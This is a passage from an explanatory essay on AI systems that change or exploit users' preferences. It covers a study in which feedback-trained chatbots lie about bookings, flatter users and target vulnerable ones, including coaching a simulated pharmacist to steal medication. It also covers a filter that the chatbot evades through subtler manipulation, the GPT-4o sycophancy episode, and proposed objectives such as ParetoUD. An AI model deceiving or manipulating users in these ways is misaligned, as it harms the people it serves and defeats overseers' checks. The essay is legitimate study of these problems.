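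Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The chatbot told users that failed bookings had succeeded, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the risks when undecided users asked for advice. It encouraged one simulated pharmacist with a gambling habit to take medication from work and sell it, and explained how to avoid getting caught. Training Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also produced large increases in harmful behavior.

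In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into a "gameable" group, who rewarded validation of harmful habits, and a group who rewarded sound advice. The background notes given to the chatbot implied that gameable users were gullible or dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behavior in that group and acted appropriately with nearly everyone else.

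The chatbot learned to target gameable users even when the notes didn't call them gullible. In follow-up runs with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the researchers changed the notes so that gameable users differed only in preferring red to blue, and the chatbot learned to target them even faster. When the researchers removed every initial difference, the chatbot could tell users apart only by their replies. It still targeted gameable users but made many mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and in 20% of those with the others.

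### Filtering out the bad conversations

The researchers tried two remedies. The first, mixing in standard safety data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the chatbots' scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that it had worked. The tests were also poor at detecting the harm, since the chatbot trained with 2% of therapy users gameable scored about the same on them as the original model.

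The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and exclude harmful ones from training. This often reduced harm, though no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely confirming bookings, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking, which the filter didn't catch. In an example Carroll gave in an October 2024 talk, a user wants tickets for an international film festival, and the chatbot replies that subtitles can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter film first.

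Carroll described this as a dangerous game of "whack a mole". After a developer removes one form of manipulation, imperfect feedback still rewards others, so a form that the detector misses can replace it. Carroll said in the talk that every remedy the team tried had failed. Williams and colleagues call the remedies partially effective in the paper, and their therapy results support that milder wording. The booking result better supports Carroll's point, because the filter removed the lie but left the chatbot with a less obvious way to get good ratings.

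The team also asked a therapy chatbot to reason before answering. Its written reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often included a plan to manipulate them. Williams and colleagues don't treat this as proof of intent, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its answer.

### Did the chatbots change what anyone wanted?

A false booking confirmation gets good feedback because the user can't see the error. It doesn't change the user's desire for a table. It may still count as influence by the DR-MDP's definitions, because a cognitive state includes beliefs and the user now believes something false. But this is very different from Alice giving up on her health. The therapy users also already wanted encouragement, and the chatbot learned to provide it.

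Williams and colleagues recognize the difference. They call what they found "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in preferences or values. Their undecided users come closest to Carroll's subject, because the chatbot affects what they choose to do, and their later ratings depend on that choice. However, the researchers had arranged for these users to enjoy the harmful choice and rate the chatbot more highly afterwards, and they concede that this is unrealistic.

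The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to exploit the people who give it, but weak evidence that such training changes their preferences. It also doesn't test the argument about long horizons. The researchers tried training over up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and harm didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

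The simulated users are an obvious weakness, especially as the same small model usually played both chatbot and user. The 2% result partly answers this objection, because it means the problem could arise even if only a few real people would reward a chatbot for endorsing a relapse. Williams and colleagues also cite evidence from real people, a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues which found that RLHF can teach models to mislead human evaluators about whether their answers to factual and coding questions are correct. That study, too, concerns mistaken judgments rather than altered preferences.

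Paid raters also offer some protection against targeting, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will rate its answer. It can learn what works on raters in general but can't tailor its answers to one person's weaknesses. Interconnects quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, making the related point that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Training on users' own thumbs-up creates that situation, and a memory of past conversations gives the model more information about the user.

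### From simulated users to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and soon withdrew it. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had tried to please users by flattering them and also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". According to a passage quoted by Willison, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this signal might have contributed to the problem, along with changes to memory and fresher data, though each change had looked beneficial by itself. The episode is consistent with Carroll's warning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback.

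In its first explanation of the sycophancy, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. That fits the clickbait example, in which users enjoy something now and regret it later. Training on longer-term satisfaction might correct this kind of sycophancy, but it would also give a model more time to gain reward by making people dependent on it.

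Carroll commented on the trend in The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025). Carroll knew of the economic incentives to train on user feedback but, because of the clear risks, had not expected the method to become "a common practice among major labs this soon". Carroll also worried that outsiders would struggle to detect the harm, because most users would see only reasonable answers and only the companies could find the few bad conversations. Users did notice the GPT-4o update's flattery because it was so widespread, so the update is not evidence that a deployed model has targeted a vulnerable minority.

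Research has not yet shown that training a model on ordinary approval leads it to change real users' preferences to make them easier to please. A study of nearly 1,000 people by OpenAI and MIT, described in The Washington Post, found that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The chatbot may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. Shen and colleagues studied AI agents that did change users' beliefs, but the researchers had given the agents hidden incentives.

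## Can assistance games or a better objective solve the problem?

Training on approval treats people's ratings as the goal, whereas Russell's assistance games treat people's behavior only as evidence of what they want. But assistance games don't settle which of a person's selves the AI should serve when their preferences change. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that would settle this and found that each either rewards unwanted influence or can rule out almost everything the AI might do.

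### Russell's proposal

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its information about them should ultimately come from human behavior.

The formal version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function by watching someone act. CIRL puts the person and a robot in the same environment, as players in a game with a shared reward R(s, a, s′; θ), where θ stands for the person's preferences. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, Russell has the person act roughly according to θ. The robot doesn't know θ and starts with a prior P(θ), which gives a probability to each θ the person might have.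 It can then update on what the person does:

P(θ | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | θ) × P(θ)

Russell's best-known result is that uncertainty about what a person wants can give a robot an incentive to leave its off switch alone. Suppose a robot is considering an action worth U to the person, but doesn't know U. It can act, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait and let the person decide. If the person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the value of acting or of switching off. For example, if U is equally likely to be +10 or −8, acting is worth 1 on average and waiting is worth 5.

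This works if the person at the switch judges by the same θ that the robot should maximize. Natural Bob would switch off a system about to show him conspiracy theories, but influenced Bob would let it run. A robot that defers to whoever is at the switch serves Bob's current preferences, even if the robot itself produced them.

Russell's *Human Compatible* lists preference change among the challenges for aligning AI with preferences, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). Carroll and colleagues also cite the book's argument that an AI trained simply to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Russell later co-authored both the 2022 recommender study and the 2024 paper, so he helped develop the challenge to his own model. Others doubted the model's premise. According to Quanta Magazine's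 *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the approach depends on robots understanding what people truly prefer, which people have long been trying to work out for themselves.

### Uncertainty about which self to serve

Carroll and colleagues discuss assistance games only briefly. They observe that research on uncertain rewards, including the 2016 paper that introduced CIRL, assumes there is one true reward function for the AI to learn about. In their model, natural Bob and influenced Bob disagree even when the AI knows both of their reward functions. This suggests a deeper objection to CIRL, though Carroll and colleagues don't spell it out.

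To see what uncertainty would do here, suppose a designer gives the robot two hypotheses: Bob's true reward function is natural Bob's, with probability p, or it is influenced Bob's. If the robot shows him conspiracy theories at k of H steps, the expected total is

p(10H − 110k) + (1 − p)(200k − 100H)

Each further exposure adds 200 − 310p, so the robot will show Bob conspiracy theories at every step unless p is above about 0.65. In an ordinary assistance game, more evidence would tend to move p toward the truth. But here both reward functions describe Bob correctly, each in its own cognitive state, so p is a weight on his two selves, and observing him can't reveal what that weight should be.

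A more cautious rule, minimax regret, picks the policy whose worst shortfall across the possible reward functions is smallest. Carroll and colleagues are confident that it would fail too, because it has to compare one self's shortfall with another's. With Bob's scores, the chosen policy would show him conspiracy theories in 20 of 31 steps, leaving each of his selves 2,200 points short of its own best outcome.

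Inverse reinforcement learning does have a place in their scheme. They match it roughly to initial reward, the objective that scores every step by the person's reward function at the start:

R_{θ₀}(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R_{θ₀}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

The match assumes that people's cognitive states don't change while they demonstrate what they want. An assistance game resembles initial reward when the AI does most of its learning early, though this is an inference and not a claim from the paper. If the AI keeps learning while the person changes, its single θ will probably blend several cognitive states.

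### How initial reward goes wrong

Carroll and colleagues show that the argument for using initial reward is wrong in two ways. The argument is that if later changes in the person never affect the score, the AI should have no reason to cause them.

The first is reward lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his reward function. The best policy under that function is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he returns to his natural self. Periodically retraining the AI might not help, since the influenced Bob would still say he wants the conspiracy theories. Similarly, if Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns what he wants, the chatbot could keep encouraging them even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

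Another of their examples uses the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. A human player starts out caring only about delivering finished dishes, but comes to enjoy whatever task they do. Putting an onion in a pot would make them like onion work more and deliver fewer dishes, which is worse by their initial preferences. A robot that maximizes initial reward may therefore stop them from putting in the first onion, even when the onion would help the team's score. A robot that maximizes real-time reward has the opposite incentive. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes onions has more to enjoy, and the robot may block the plates until the player starts working with onions.

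The other failure is that optimizing initial reward can push a person away from the preferences they started with. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man they call Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he would hate it if he became one. The best policy under his initial reward function is to get him to write poetry and keep him at it, though he would then score every step at −10. That policy would remain the best under the initial function however low his later scores were.

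Carroll and colleagues object that initial reward gives no weight to what Derek wants later, when he is living as an unhappy poet. Someone might reply that he chose that life, but their objection doesn't require them to deny that his original ambition counts for something.

### Letting the preferences change

A defender of assistance games could drop the assumption that θ is fixed. The game would then include a model of how θ changes from step to step, and the AI would try to track its current value. Researchers have taken a step toward this by modeling people who are still learning what they like. The AI can then aim at their underlying preferences, or at what they would want if they knew more.

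Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a partial solution. It works when people's preferences change because they learn something. But preferences also change when people drift, decide to take up a new way of life, or adapt to circumstances that may be oppressive or addictive. In those cases, their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones, so asking what they would want if they knew more doesn't determine which set to use.

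The modeling might be feasible in principle. Carroll and colleagues sketch a procedure that groups many people by cognitive state, learns a reward function for each group, and estimates from records of their interactions how people move between groups. The procedure requires knowing which cognitive state each person is in. An assistance game would also have to distinguish a change in the person from a correction to the AI's earlier guess, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a gap in the research. Even then, the designer would have to specify which θ to use to score each step.

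### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making that choice. Some correspond to methods already in use, and two are their own: constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD.

| Objective | What it optimizes | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Each step, scored by the person's reward function at that step | Rewards converting Bob once the horizon reaches three steps |
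| Final reward | Every step, scored by the reward function at the end | Ignores all earlier selves, so converting Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | Every step, scored by the reward function at the start | Causes lock-in, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step, scored by the reward functions the person would probably have had under inaction | Gives up on improving on that course, and still makes Derek a poet |
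| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's reward functions on their course under inaction | Rules out welcome influence, and often allows only inaction |
| Myopic (one-step) reward | The next step alone, scored by the current reward function | Still chooses clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | Every step, scored by one reward function that the designer selects | Needs someone to select it, and can still push the person away from it |
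| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that every reachable reward function rates at least as high as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

They worked out what each objective recommends for Bob, Derek, the clickbait reader, Diana, and a man whom an AI can frighten into drinking more water. They then graded the results, warning that the grades are moral judgments readers may dispute. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoided every outcome they marked as undesirable. But constrained real-time reward did so by choosing inaction in all five cases, and ParetoUD by choosing it in four. The examples are tiny and were designed to expose failures, so they don't show how often an objective would fail in practice. They do show that none of the other six objectives is safe to adopt as a general rule.

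### An early remedy for recommenders

Natural shifts reward comes from the 2022 recommender study, in which Carroll and colleagues tried to keep a system from changing its users too much. They listed a few "safe shifts" that they were fairly willing to trust, without claiming to know which changes are good, and penalized a recommender for moving users far from those shifts.

They used two kinds of safe shift: no change from the user's initial preferences, and the change that would occur if the user saw a random selection of items, which approximates having no recommender. The penalized recommender maximized the sum of three scores for the items users chose: how engaging the items were under the users' current preferences, under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have had if shown random items.

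By design, the simulated users tended to adopt preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. They also chose less randomly in some regions of the space of possible preferences, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. A neural network learned from 7,500 recorded sequences of ten interactions each to predict how preferences would change, using only what the system had shown and what users had picked. Its predictions were nearly as good as those of a method that was given the true rules.

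In the main comparison, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users:

| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove users into one small region of preferences and got the most engagement. But judged by the users' original preferences, their new choices had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this. It also worked when the recommender trained on the neural network's simulation of users, as a company would probably have to do to avoid experimenting on real users.

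Carroll and colleagues call the drop in engagement slight, but it was about 30%, which a company might not accept. The two columns that improved are the ones the penalty targeted, so the result shows that designers can enforce a standard like this, but not that it is the right one. The researchers also chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and real users may change in more complicated ways.

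The 2024 paper criticizes the idea more strongly. Without his assistant, Derek would have kept his ambition to be a poet and never acted on it. He would therefore have wanted to be a poet at every point in his natural course, and an AI that scores its actions by those preferences will make him one.

### A veto for every self

ParetoUD doesn't try to identify the right self or to prevent all influence. It asks whether the person would be better off with the AI than without it, by the standard of every self they could become. Write EU_θ(π) for the expected total reward of policy π, scored throughout by the reward function of cognitive state θ. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

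EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Carroll and colleagues took the idea from game theory, where a deal should leave no participant wishing they had stayed out. Inaction always passes this test, so they add a second condition, Pareto efficiency. The AI must choose from the policies that pass, and it must not choose one if another of them is at least as good under every reward function and better under at least one.

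Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can persuade Taylor to choose either career, or it can do nothing and leave Taylor undecided. The undecided Taylor would be equally happy with both careers, the cook would prefer to have become a cook, and the teacher to have become a teacher. No policy is best for all three versions of Taylor, but all three agree that staying undecided is worst. Both careers are therefore unambiguously desirable. Both are also efficient, since switching careers would make the cook or the teacher worse off. ParetoUD rules out inaction here and lets the AI encourage either career.

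Bob's selves have no such common ground. Every exposure to a conspiracy theory lowers natural Bob's total by 110 points relative to inaction, so he vetoes any policy that includes one, which leaves only inaction. That seems right for Bob, but Diana's case has the same numbers, so tired Diana's veto prevents her trainer from ever nudging her. Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD is conservative. They suggest that if it rules out everything but inaction for a system, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

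That advice makes sense for a conspiracy feed. It is harder to accept for tutors and therapy chatbots, because their purpose is to change people, and a person may object at some point during the change. The rule also gives a veto to the person in every cognitive state the AI could bring about, including states it would be terrible to bring about. A more persuasive AI can bring about more of these states, so the rule could become stricter as systems become more capable. And because the rule compares everything with inaction, it also has the problem of defining inaction.

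ParetoUD also doesn't help to choose between Taylor's careers. Carroll and colleagues would break the tie arbitrarily, though they mention that methods from social choice theory might divide the gains fairly among the selves. Their version has the advantage that it never has to compare one self's points with another's.

### Acceptable help and the good assistant

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive standard of optimal behavior when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another without one. A friend can help Alice in a way most of us would accept, without a theory of which version of Alice has authority. They also point to voting, which works well enough despite proofs that no method of combining preferences has every property one would want. They hope AI assistants could likewise make acceptable trade-offs. This standard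 is easier to meet than optimality, but it leaves open who decides what is acceptable. One company's assistant may also advise millions of people, far more than a friend does.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include Carroll, go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target. They think an AI should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good general-purpose assistant. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because developers ask raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful. The ratings are therefore evidence about a standard of helpfulness rather than about what the raters want for themselves.

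On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants, which keeps the central idea of Russell's proposal. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. An AI following ParetoUD, by contrast, could talk Taylor into either career. A good assistant also lets people's values grow and change, but avoids manipulating them.

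A criticism in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper also applies to the DR-MDP. Dividing a person into selves and asking how to weigh them ignores what makes those selves one person, who makes plans and carries them out over time. A role-based standard avoids this problem because its target doesn't change whenever the user's preferences do. But a rule against manipulation still requires someone to say which changes are legitimate, a question the DR-MDP left open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate the answer, and they don't claim to know what it would be.

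They also propose a technical change that could support such a standard. An assistant that adds up its rewards across the tasks it receives has an incentive to persuade users to give it easier ones. They suggest instead an AI that prefers one outcome to another only when both follow from the same sequence of tasks. It would try to do each task well but have no reliable tendency to steer users toward particular tasks. If the same rule were applied to cognitive states instead of tasks, which they don't do, the AI would have no reason to convert Bob, but no reason to energize Diana either. They add that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into AI systems at scale.

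The ideal of a good assistant doesn't settle Alice's case either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, which is a reason to keep refusing Alice fast food. But they also hold that an assistant should respect a person's autonomy, which is a reason to order it.
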